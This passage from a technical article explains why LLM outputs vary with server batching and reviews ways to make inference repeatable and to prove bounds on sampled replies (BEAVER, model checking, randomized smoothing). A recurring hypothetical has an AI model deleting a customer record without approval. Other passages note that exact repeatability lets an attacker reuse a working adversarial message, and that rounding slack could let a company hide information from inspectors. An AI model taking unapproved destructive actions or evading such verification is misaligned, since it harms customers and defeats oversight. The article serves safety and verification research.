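| One number after another | 40.0 + 0.04 = 40.04, rounded to 40.0; 40.0 − 38.0 = 2.00; 2.00 + 0.04 = 2.04 | 2.04 |
| In two pairs | 40.0 + 0.04 = 40.04, rounded to 40.0; −38.0 + 0.04 = −37.96, rounded to −38.0; 40.0 − 38.0 = 2.00 | 2.00 |

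If "archive" has a score of 2.02, the model at temperature 0 writes "delete" when the numbers are added in one order and "archive" when they are added in the other. Neither order gives the exact total. Three digits is a plausible level of precision, since a popular 16-bit format for language models keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, although the chips usually keep more while they add.

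A computer can get different totals when it adds the same numbers in different orders. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines added eight numbers whose exact total is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers.

The order changes because of how servers divide work on their chips. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which contain many units that work in parallel. A GPU runs small programs called kernels, each of which performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Each kernel divides its work among the units so that few sit idle, and the best division depends on how many requests are in the batch.

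Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with two units and rows of four numbers. If the batch holds one request, there is only one row to add, so each unit adds half of it and the chip then combines the two partial sums. This is the paired order in the table. With four requests, there are enough rows to keep both units busy, so each unit adds whole rows from left to right. In the example above, the output would be "archive" on a quiet server and "delete" on a busy one, because the kernels lack batch invariance, which would keep a request's result the same whatever the batch size. The user cannot see how busy the server is, so the system is non-deterministic to the user even if every kernel always gives the same result for the same batch.

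The text of other customers' requests does not normally affect the answer. In Cankaya's experiments, the number of requests in the batch affected the answer, but their contents never did. Models that send each token to a few specialised parts of the network may be an exception. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Vosti* that a limit on the capacity of those parts can make one request's result depend on another's tokens.

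### How one token changes the rest of the text

Most rounding differences have no visible effect at temperature 0, because the most probable token is usually well ahead of the next. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. The model then generates the rest of its answer from the changed text.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, then repeated them on a server that received six requests a second and grouped them into batches. Each answer was 512 tokens long. In the 80 requests they plotted, the two answers commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first different token, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

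Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the company used kernels that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

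This difference is harmless because Queens is in New York City. But the same mechanism could make a model output "ask" on one run and "delete" on another if the two words had nearly equal probability.

### True non-determinism and hidden conditions

Thinking Machines argues that when a language model writes text, these differences don't come from parallel units finishing in an unpredictable order, although engineers often give that explanation. The order in which units finish can change the order in which the chip adds their results if it uses atomic additions, where each unit adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. According to the company, the kernels involved normally contain no atomic additions. As a simple check, it multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result every time.

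Cankaya, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested this distinction more widely in June 2026. The study used two common programs for running models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without turning on any special repeatability setting. Results were identical to the last bit when the type of chip, the software, the number format, the division of work between chips, and the batch size stayed the same. Results also matched across different physical cards of the same type.

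Cankaya found true non-determinism only in some models whose numbers were stored as integers. Qwen 3 8B, for instance, gave repeatable results with one kernel for unpacking the integers and varying results with another, whose code contained atomic additions.

The strongest evidence that these results are repeatable is that a program can predict them without a GPU. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and copies each rounding step of the GPU and its software. It reproduces the order of additions inside the chip, the points where the software shortens numbers to 16 bits, and the chip's approximations of functions such as exponentials. One of these functions required a 4-gigabyte table of the hardware's output for every possible 32-bit input. In one test on an attention block of Qwen3-4B, using a 4,000-token text, the emulator matched all 71 million intermediate numbers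 exactly. Cankaya also validated a full pass through the model's 36 layers.

The emulator covers only Nvidia chips and does not yet handle models that route tokens to specialised parts, a group that includes most of the largest models. On one generation of chips, short texts sometimes trigger proprietary kernels that the emulator cannot reproduce.

Even the same batch can give different results. In tests on Nvidia's GH200 chip, *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that rerunning a model within the same process gave bit-identical results at only 30 percent of positions. A standard software setting for deterministic behaviour did not help. The cause was an attention routine in cuDNN, one of Nvidia's libraries, and turning it off made every position match without slowing generation. An investigator should therefore run one fixed batch twice before attributing different answers to server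 load. If the two runs differ, some component is itself non-deterministic, and recording the batch size will not make the results repeat.

### How much the differences matter

Xin and colleagues provide the best measurement of how load affects answers. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0 under three loads: 8 problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. The load alone changed the text of 790 answers and the final result of 33, or 2.5 percent of the problems. The share of correct answers rose only from 93.7 percent at the lightest load to 94.0 percent at the heaviest. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the final result changed on 16 problems.

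A test that measures an average may give a reliable figure without showing which cases will fail next time. It can help support a guarantee about the failure rate in use, but it is much less useful for a claim that the assistant handled a particular request correctly and will do so again.

Fu and colleagues looked at the probabilities instead of the text. They ran four models on Nvidia and Huawei chips, batching the same question with different questions each time. In all four models, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. They conclude that rounding also affects the output at temperatures above 0, because it changes the probabilities from which the software draws.

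The formula for temperature explains part of this pattern. At temperature 1, a small change d in one token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)d. This is 0.25d when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01d when p is 0.99. For the same d, the formula predicts nearly three times as much variation when p is 0.5 as when it is 0.1, but Fu and colleagues found that the variation was roughly level across that range.

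Under the same formula, if "delete" has a probability of one in a million at some point in the text, raising its score by 0.04 increases the probability only to about 1.04 in a million. Such differences can accumulate over a long answer, but for a sampled model rounding seems unlikely to turn a very rare error into a common one. Rounding can have a larger effect at temperature 0, where it may change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

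### Ways to make results repeat, and their costs

The direct remedy is to write batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order no matter how many other requests are present. Thinking Machines did this for the three operations that involve long sums: matrix multiplication, attention, and a step that rescales the model's internal values. Attention was the hardest, because the software may process a text all at once or in pieces and may reuse stored results from earlier. The company solved this by cutting the text into pieces of a fixed size. A text of 1,000 tokens then always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas the usual method might cut it into four equal pieces, or a different number, depending on how busy the chip is.

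Adding numbers in a fixed order can leave parts of the chip idle. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one solution. The company's engineers wrote two attention kernels. One processes each text on a single unit of the chip, and the other spreads a text over several units when some would otherwise be idle. Both add in exactly the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing the result.

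LLM-42 takes a different approach and lets the model write with ordinary fast kernels before checking the result:

1. The server generates a stretch of tokens in the usual way, in batches of whatever size is convenient.
2. It then runs the same tokens through the model again in a check of fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same.
3. If the tokens match, it releases them to the user, together with one further token from the check.
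4. If they don't match, it keeps those before the first mismatch, takes the next token from the check, discards the rest and resumes from there.

The server also replaces its stored intermediate results with those from the check, since small differences in them could affect later tokens. The method depends on mismatches being uncommon. Its main advantage is that only requests that need repeatable output have to go through the check.

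CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, keeps the standard kernels but controls the batch size. It processes each prompt separately, then fills every batch up to a fixed size with dummy requests while the model generates its answer, so that the kernels always divide the work in the same way. This relies on most standard kernels treating every position in a batch of a given size alike. Detent, from Xin and colleagues, is based on the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Results can still vary because the software selects a different kernel, or different settings for a kernel, as the batch changes. Detent identifies which of the values behind that selection must stay fixed and sets them before the server starts.

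| Approach | Reported cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines | 42 seconds against 26 for 1,000 short outputs from Qwen-3-8B (55 seconds before a better attention kernel) | Little effort spent on speed |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, measured by Gond and colleagues | 24 to 36 percent less output per second on large jobs | One request that needs it slows the whole batch, by 56 percent in one test |
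| *DeepSeek-V4* | "Negligible" for attention while generating, by the company's own account | Needs specially written kernels |
| LLM-42, Gond and colleagues | About 2 percent less output per second when one request in 11 needs repeatability | Cost rises with the share of requests that need it |
| CoRun, Zhao and colleagues | 15 to 324 percent more output per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but usually less than standard vLLM | Wasteful when few requests are active |
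| Detent, Xin and colleagues | 4 to 17 percent more time per token than standard settings | Up to 4.17 times as slow if tuned for the wrong kind of traffic |

These figures come from the developers of competing systems, who used different models, chips and comparisons, so they are not a reliable way to rank the systems. Thinking Machines ran its speed test on a far smaller model than the one that produced 80 different answers, so its results do not show how much making the larger model repeatable would slow it down.

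The slowdown from making outputs deterministic seems to be shrinking. With Llama-3.1-8B and 12 requests a second, Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode more than doubled the median response time, from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. Xin and colleagues later tested the same model on a newer version of SGLang and a somewhat different chip, at 12 to 18 requests a second, and found an increase of 39 to 49 percent. Their own system added only 3.5 to 5.1 percent.

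It therefore seems wrong to say that language models are non-deterministic by nature, at least in their arithmetic. Operators have accepted variation in return for speed, and they can now remove most of that variation with a modest slowdown. But a company that rents its model can't make these fixes itself and depends on the provider to offer a repeatable mode.

### What "deterministic" should cover

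Batch size is only one of the conditions that vary inside a server. The server may process a long prompt all at once or in chunks. It may compute a token's intermediate results while processing a prompt or while generating an answer. It may also store those results in the KV cache and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. Qin and colleagues argue that a useful definition of determinism has to cover the whole system.

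Their definition assumes a fixed configuration, which includes the model, the number formats, and everything about the hardware and software that affects the numbers. Each request produces a sequence of outputs, and each output consists of the chosen token and the complete list of scores. The system is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial state of the random-number generator produce sequences that are identical until the shorter one ends, since a run may stop early. Nothing else on the server may affect the tokens or scores, including other requests, timing and stored results.

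Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this standard. They used two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-4B, and two versions of the attention software, FlashAttention-3 and Triton. For each combination they made 784 comparisons: 296 with different batches, 90 with the prompt split into different chunks, 384 between reading and writing the same text, and 14 with and without stored results. A comparison counted as a match only if every bit of every score agreed.

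| System and mode | Matches of 784, Llama3.1-8B | Matches of 784, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention-3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention-3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

Three of the four special settings passed every comparison on Llama3.1-8B, but all four had mismatches in every category on Gemma3-4B. The researchers traced some of the mismatches to Gemma's attention, which in some layers covers only a limited stretch of the preceding text. FlashAttention-3 uses a length that covers the whole batch to determine whether the limit is needed, and this affects how it divides the work.

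The test is much stricter than comparing text, since many of these mismatches would not change any words. Qin and colleagues say the mismatches need not be bugs, because the two modes may still be adequate for their developers' intended uses. But a buyer should not infer from the label "deterministic mode" that a given model will repeat its results under every condition, and should ask for tests on that model with the same attention software.

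Vosti, the system that Qin and colleagues built, comes with a proof as well as tests. The first part of the proof covers the program that schedules requests and manages stored results. It shows that every stored result equals the one the model would compute afresh from the same text, so each list of scores depends only on the text of that request so far. The second part covers the kernels. An automatic tool compares two uses of the same kernel, for instance with one request and with many, and proves that both perform the same operations in the same order on the relevant numbers.

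The proof doesn't depend on what the model will output. The part about scheduling treats each kernel as an unknown function that gives the same result for the same input. This illustrates the weakness in reading (c), because the researchers established a fact about all of the system's outputs without predicting any of them. However, that fact covers only whether outputs repeat, not what they contain.

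Qin and colleagues' proof for Vosti assumes that the compiler and the chip work as expected, that their tool translates the kernels correctly, and that the two parts of the proof fit together. It also assumes that no infinite or undefined numbers arise during attention, which the system doesn't check while it runs. The current version works on a single GPU and does not support models that route tokens to specialised parts. On tasks that mostly involve generating text, Vosti is faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and slower than either program with standard settings. Verifying its 14,000 lines of code took about 65,000 lines of proof.

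### What repeatability is good for

A company whose AI assistant has deleted a record without approval will want to reproduce the run. If engineers can repeat it exactly, they can change one thing at a time and test a fix on the case that caused the damage.

This requires good records, which the company has to start keeping before anything goes wrong. Cankaya lists what someone needs in order to reproduce the arithmetic when the server does not use batch-invariant kernels:

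- the exact type of chip
- the model's numbers, in the format used
- the way the work was divided between chips
- the versions of all software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step

If the server reads prompts and writes answers in the same batch, the list should also include the length of each text in the batch and the stage it had reached. To replay the assistant's run, the company would also need the temperature, the seed and the full input text, including tool results. Apart from the input text, most of these items rarely change, and the batch size adds one number per step.

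The same records would let an outsider check what a company says it computed. Cankaya has in mind an agreement between rival countries to restrain AI development, in which an inspector recomputes a random sample of declared runs. If a fraction p of the records is false, a sample of k records includes at least one false record with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.001 and k = 3,200, this probability is about 0.96. It does not depend on the total number of records, as long as there are many more than k, so a small inspection can cover a very large operation. Exact results make the comparison simple, because any difference needs an explanation. If inspectors had to tolerate small discrepancies, a company could hide information in them or disguise a software change as rounding. Sampling can only expose false statements about recorded runs, so inspectors would need another method to find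 runs the company never declared.

Because batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of batch size on the output, they also remove the evidence of how many requests the chip was processing. Cankaya suggests that an inspector who wants that evidence may prefer ordinary kernels, whose rounding errors can identify the hardware and software used.

Developers have their own reasons to want repeatability during training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers and another usually recomputes their probabilities to adjust the model. Rounding differences between the two can destabilise training. When Xin and colleagues repeated a training recipe known for this problem, the model's average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 between steps 299 and 500. With Detent, which made the two programs agree exactly, it rose to 0.843. A statistical correction can also keep training stable,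 as Thinking Machines showed in one run. Repeatability also helps with debugging. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, when training suddenly goes wrong, engineers can find the numerical cause more easily if they can repeat the same steps.

### What repeatability does not provide

None of this makes the assistant less likely to delete a record wrongly. Qin and colleagues say explicitly that their definition does not require correctness. An engine that returned zero for every score and the same token every time would satisfy it. So would one that never answered, because the definition compares only the outputs that appear.

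Repeatability can even help an attacker, because a message that works once will work every time the assistant receives the same text under the same configuration. The attacker no longer has to send it several times and risk that the failed attempts alert somebody. An attacker who can run the same model privately may be able to find such a message before contacting the company.

Exact repetition also applies only to identical input. If a customer adds a comma, or writes a day later when the date in the prompt has changed, the input is different and the assistant may respond differently.

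## Proving bounds on outputs that are chosen at random

If the company leaves sampling on, its assistant can answer the same message in many ways, but the company can still ask for a proof that covers all of them. Computer scientists have proved facts about programs with unspecified or random choices since the 1970s, and some now apply similar methods to language models.

### Proofs that hold for every choice

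*Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) introduced a notation for programs that may act differently, and even end in different states, when run from the same starting state. A guarded command is an instruction preceded by a condition, called the guard. If several guards are true at once, the machine may carry out any one of their instructions.

For example, two guarded commands can sort three numbers a, b and c. The first is "if a > b, swap a and b", and the second is "if b > c, swap b and c". The machine repeats either command for as long as at least one guard is true. If the numbers start as 3, 2, 1, both guards are true and the machine can take two routes:

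- 3, 2, 1 → 2, 3, 1 → 2, 1, 3 → 1, 2, 3
- 3, 2, 1 → 3, 1, 2 → 1, 3, 2 → 1, 2, 3

We can prove that the program works without listing the routes. It stops only when both guards are false, which means that a ≤ b ≤ c. It must stop because each swap removes one out-of-order pair, and there are at most three.

Dijkstra's general rule for a choice between guarded commands is

wp(IF, R) = (B_1 or … or B_n) and, for every i, (B_i ⇒ wp(S_i, R))

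Here B_i is a guard, S_i is its instruction, and R is the result the programmer wants. wp(S, R) is the weakest condition on the starting state that ensures S finishes with R true. The rule requires that at least one guard is true and that every instruction the machine may choose leads to R. The rule contains no probabilities, so the proof holds however the machine chooses.

### A random test with a proved error rate

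Other programs sometimes give wrong answers, but come with a proof of how often. Encryption software needs large prime numbers, and it commonly tests candidates with a method that Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed. One round on an odd number n works like this:

1. Write n − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd.
2. Pick a random number a from 1 to n − 1.
3. Find the remainder when n divides a^d, then square it and take the remainder again, until there are s remainders.
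4. If the first remainder is 1, or if any of them is n − 1, the number passes. Otherwise it is certainly not prime.

For example, when n = 25, n − 1 = 2^3 × 3. If a is 2, the remainders are 8, 14 and 21, so the test correctly rejects 25. If a is 7, the first two remainders are 18 and 24, so 25 passes even though it is not prime. Of the 24 possible choices of a, only 1, 7, 18 and 24 let 25 pass.

For every odd number that is not prime, at most a quarter of the possible values of *a* are misleading. If each round picks *a* independently, the chance that such a number passes k rounds is therefore at most 4^-k. For k = 40 this is about 8 × 10^-25. Fifteen rounds bring it below the 10^-9 limit that aviation uses.

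This is a "rare on each prompt" guarantee, because the limit holds for every n, including one chosen by an attacker who cannot predict the random numbers. The randomness is useful because if the program always used a = 7, an attacker could submit 25 and succeed every time.

Repeating runs would protect against the assistant's errors in the same way if someone could prove that it errs at most a quarter of the time on every prompt. Nobody has proved such a bound for a language model, so there could be prompts on which the assistant always errs, and on those all 40 runs would be wrong.

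### Agreement that deterministic rules cannot guarantee

In one well-known problem, randomness makes a guarantee possible. Several computers each hold a 0 or a 1 and must agree on one value by exchanging messages. Messages can take any length of time, and a computer may crash, so a computer waiting for a reply can't distinguish a crashed computer from a slow one. In the early 1980s, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a correct agreement under these conditions, even if at most one computer crashes, because some pattern of delays can always keep the computers undecided for ever.

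Michael Ben-Or published a randomised protocol in 1983. It works if fewer than half of the computers crash. Let f be the largest number that may do so. In each round:

1. Every computer sends its value to all the others and waits until it has values from all but f computers.
2. If more than half of all the computers reported the same value, it proposes that value to the others. If not, it tells them that it has no proposal.
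3. It again waits for messages from all but f computers. If more than f of them propose a value, it decides on that value. If at least one does, it adopts the value for the next round. If none does, it flips a coin to choose its next value.

Two computers cannot propose different values in the same round, because each value would need the support of more than half of the computers. If one computer decides, more than f computers made the same proposal. Every other working computer misses at most f messages, so it sees at least one of those proposals and adopts the value. The computers therefore never decide on different values, whatever the results of the coin flips.

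Only the time the computers take to agree is random. If the coins have at least a 1 in 4 chance of producing a common value in each round, the chance that the computers are still undecided after k rounds is at most 0.75^k. For k = 50, this is below one in a million. An endless series of unlucky flips is conceivable but has probability zero, so Ben-Or's protocol reaches agreement with probability 1.

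### Noise that produces a certificate

Randomness can also help to prove something about a neural network. An attacker can often make an image classifier give the wrong label by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. In randomised smoothing, the user adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this label can withstand:

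R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The noise in each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The winning label is given to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies, and no other label is given to more than p_B. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. No change smaller than R can alter the label, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

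If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker can alter 1,000 pixel values by about 5 of 255 levels each and stay within that radius.

The proof uses the worst case, which is the classifier whose winning label would lose the largest share when the image is shifted. With two labels, the winning label keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) after a shift of size r. In the example, a shift of 0.4 can reduce the share from 90 percent to no less than 68 percent, and the label's majority is guaranteed until the shift reaches 0.64. The theorem requires no assumptions about the classifier's internal structure, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also show that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two shares alone.

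The noise makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier labelled 67 percent of images correctly, and 49 percent correctly with a certified radius of 0.5. With enough noise to certify some images at a radius of 3.0, it labelled 44 percent correctly, and 12 percent correctly with that larger radius.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so users estimate it from a sample of noisy copies of the input. The formula is exact, but because p_A is estimated, the certificate is a confidence bound with a small chance of being wrong. The method also depends on small changes to the input being harmless, which is reasonable for pixels but less so for text, where adding "not" can reverse an instruction.

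### The tree of possible replies

A language model's replies to one prompt form a tree. The root is the empty reply, and each branch adds one token. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its path. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^150 possible replies of 32 tokens.

At any temperature above 0, softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities, gives every reply in the tree a nonzero probability. So under plain sampling, nobody can guarantee that the model will never write the command to delete a record.

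The probability may still be too small to matter. If the command needs 20 tokens and each has a probability of one in a thousand, the whole command's probability is 10^-60. Because real software rounds, a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest gets a probability of exactly zero in common 32-bit arithmetic. But the probabilities depend on the prompt, and an attacker looks for a prompt that makes the command likely.

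An operator can make a token's probability exactly zero by masking it. The software replaces the token's score with minus infinity before applying softmax, and the exponential of minus infinity is zero. In the earlier example with "ask" at 0.60, "archive" at 0.30 and "delete" at 0.10, masking "delete" leaves "ask" at 0.667 and "archive" at 0.333.

Two common sampling rules set the probability of less likely tokens to zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The tokens they remove depend on the text so far. In the example, top-k sampling with k = 2 excludes "delete", but "delete" might be the most probable token after a different message, so neither rule bans deletions.

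A ban has to apply to the whole command rather than to a single token. If the software masks only the token "delete", the model may still spell the word from "del" and "ete", and it can no longer write a harmless sentence such as "I will not delete anything". A better rule checks the text so far and masks any token that would complete a forbidden command. The proof then resembles Dijkstra's because it shows that every remaining choice is acceptable.

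### How BEAVER bounds a probability

If nothing masks the forbidden replies, we need to know how probable they are. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's reply to one prompt satisfies a property. The bounds are sound, meaning they cannot be wrong if their assumptions hold. The user supplies the model, the prompt and an oracle that judges complete replies.

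The program explores the tree from the root and keeps a list of its current end points, called the frontier. Each end point is a complete reply that the oracle has judged, a complete reply still waiting for judgement, or an unfinished reply. The program repeats the following steps:

1. It selects the most probable end point that is still unresolved.
2. If that reply is unfinished, the program runs the model once on it, which gives the probability of every possible next token, and adds all the continuations to the frontier.
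3. If the reply is complete, the oracle judges it.
4. The program stops when every unresolved end point has a probability at or below a chosen tolerance, or when it has used up its budget of model runs.

Suppose a customer asks the assistant to close an account, but nobody has approved a deletion. Each reply ends after its second part, to keep the tree small, and the tolerance is 0.01.

| Action | Probability of the reply so far | Lower bound on safe | Upper bound on safe |
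|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the root into "ask", "archive" and "delete" | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Expand "ask" | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge "ask a manager": safe | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Expand "archive" | 0.30 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Judge "archive the account": safe | 0.29 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Expand "delete" | 0.10 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Judge "delete nothing yet": safe | 0.04 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Judge "delete the record": violation | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

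The remaining 0.08 belongs to many other continuations, none with a probability above 0.01, so the program stops after four runs of the model. The safe probability would be 0.90 if all the unresolved replies were violations and 0.98 if all were safe, so the failure probability on this prompt is between 0.02 and 0.10.

A smaller tolerance would narrow the gap between the bounds. If the program resolved another 0.05 of the probability, and the oracle found 0.04 of it safe and 0.01 in violation, the bounds would become 0.94 and 0.97.

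The bounds hold at every step because each possible reply is either on the frontier or continues exactly one unfinished reply there. When the program expands a reply, the probabilities of the continuations add up to that of the original, so no probability is lost. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that this order of exploration requires the fewest expansions, because any method has to expand every unfinished reply whose probability exceeds the tolerance, and theirs expands only those.

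A real model has too many tokens for the program to keep every continuation, so the program discards the least probable ones. The upper bound on the probability of a safe reply counts all the discarded continuations as safe, and the lower bound leaves them out. Both bounds therefore remain true, though discarding continuations can widen the gap between them.

### What BEAVER found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. They chose three tasks and 300 prompts for each, and placed every request in an adversarial context that pressed the model to misbehave:

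- **Privacy:** the model completes a list of email addresses. A reply of up to 16 tokens is a violation if it contains one of 3,294 addresses from the Enron company's leaked emails.
- **Secure code:** the model continues a C or C++ program. A continuation of up to 32 tokens is a violation if it matches a pattern on a benchmark's list of insecure code.
- **Toxicity:** the model completes a sentence in up to 32 tokens. The reply is a violation if an automatic classifier gives any part of it, counted from the start, a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

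A prompt is called "risky" if the program proves that the model violates the property more than 10 percent of the time, and "safe" if it proves that the rate is at most 10 percent. The program leaves all other prompts undecided.

| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Secure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
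| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The verdicts on email addresses are the most complete because the replies are short and a few addresses have most of the probability. Secure code has the most prompts without a verdict. The results also differ by task. Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts on toxicity, but more than a third of its prompts were risky on secure code.

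The researchers compared BEAVER with a simpler program that samples whole replies and adds up the probability of each distinct one. Its bounds are also sound, but drawing the same reply again doesn't tighten them. With the same budget, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky on the toxicity task, but only 1.2 times as many on the secure code task. On the privacy task, the two reached almost the same verdicts, but the sampling program needed 13 times as many model runs. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on each of the two longer tasks.

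These are real proofs about sampled outputs, but the threshold is lenient. A prompt counts as safe even if one reply in ten is a violation, whereas the target worked out for the company's assistant was about 2.7 failures per billion jobs. On secure code, Wadhwa and colleagues reduced the tolerance for Qwen3-4B from 0.01 to 0.001 and then to 0.0001. The average gap between the bounds shrank from 0.393 to 0.247 and then to 0.153, and each reduction in tolerance required five to six times as many model runs. If that pattern continued, shrinking the gap to one in a billion would take about 40 more reductions. This rough extrapolation suggests that exploring the tree will not prove very low failure rates for varied replies of this length.

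Less random sampling makes the proof much easier, as the results for Qwen3-4B on secure code show:

| Sampling setting | Risky | Safe | Open | Model runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, all tokens | 103 | 53 | 144 | 1,134 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98 | 148 | 54 | 531 |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 102 | 189 | 9 | 305 |
| Temperature 0 | 85 | 215 | 0 | 27 |

At temperature 0 the tree has a single path, so one reply is enough to show whether the model writes insecure code for a given prompt. It did so on 85 of the 300 prompts, and would do so every time. Removing the random choice reduced the number of risky prompts only modestly.

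Small numerical differences in the probabilities that the server reported also affected these results, so two runs of the same experiment gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts. The bounds are mathematically exact, but they assume that the model in service computes the same probabilities as the model under test. The repeatable kernels described earlier would help make that assumption true.

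### Searching only for violations

A lower bound above zero on the failure probability is enough to show that a model can fail. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the tree of possible replies for harmful ones and add up their probabilities. The total is a sound lower bound because any harmful replies the search missed could only increase it.

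To guide the search, the method first compares the model's average internal values on 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies. The difference gives a direction that tends to accompany harmful text. The search then favours branches that are probable and whose internal values point in that direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful replies, but the bound remains true.

In one test, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank. At temperature 0.8, with sampling limited to the ten most probable tokens, the search proved that the probability of a harmful reply was at least 9.2 × 10^-7. At temperature 0.2, the proven minimum was 5.8 × 10^-10. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful reply at either setting. From those samples, a standard statistical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, could show only that the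 probability at temperature 0.8 was probably between zero and 12 percent.

The lower bound disproves the claim that the model never gives a harmful answer to this question. A buyer can't use it to judge whether harmful answers are rare, because the true rate could be one in a million or one in ten.

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own implementation of this method on 50 prompts from each of two tasks, with two models. On secure code, it proved 12 prompts risky for one model and 13 for the other, while BEAVER proved 19 and 18. On toxicity, it proved 6 and 20, while BEAVER proved 8 and 47. The method can never prove a prompt safe. The comparison favours BEAVER somewhat, because it tested whether failures exceed 10 percent, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search to find far rarer failures.

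### Model checking a shortened tree

Model checking is an older technique in which a program examines every state that a system can reach. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, apply it to text by treating each partial reply as a state and each next token as a random step to another state. They write the resulting model in PRISM, whose guarded commands are like Dijkstra's except that each can assign probabilities to its possible results.

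The user then asks a question in PCTL, a logic for statements about probability and time. P(F φ) is the probability that φ becomes true at some point, and P(G φ) is the probability that φ is true throughout. For the assistant, φ could be "the text contains no unapproved delete command", and the company could require P(G φ) to be at least 0.999.

Gross and colleagues keep the number of states manageable by considering only the most probable tokens at each step, adding them in order of probability until their total probability reaches a limit α or their number reaches a limit k. The remaining probability goes to a single end state that represents everything else the model might have written.

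Researchers gave several models the opening "The player won because" and measured how likely the next five tokens were to lean towards male terms. For Mistral-7B the probability was 3.65 percent. The calculation covered 255,085 states and took about 13 hours. Other experiments used between 2 and 10 tokens.

Gross and colleagues call their results exact, but they are exact only for the shortened tree, not the full model. With α = 0.8 and five tokens, the shortened tree may contain as little as 0.8^5, or 33 percent, of the model's probability, and even less if the limit k applies first. They report a probability of 0.0000 for Gemma-7B on the same test, but this does not show that the model never uses such terms. In a smaller test with two tokens, allowing up to 32,000 tokens at each step instead of 9 changed the result for Gemma-2B from 0.004 to 0.005.

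BEAVER avoids this problem by including the discarded probability in its upper bound. But PCTL can express requirements about the order of events, such as that approval must come before deletion.

### Limits of these proofs

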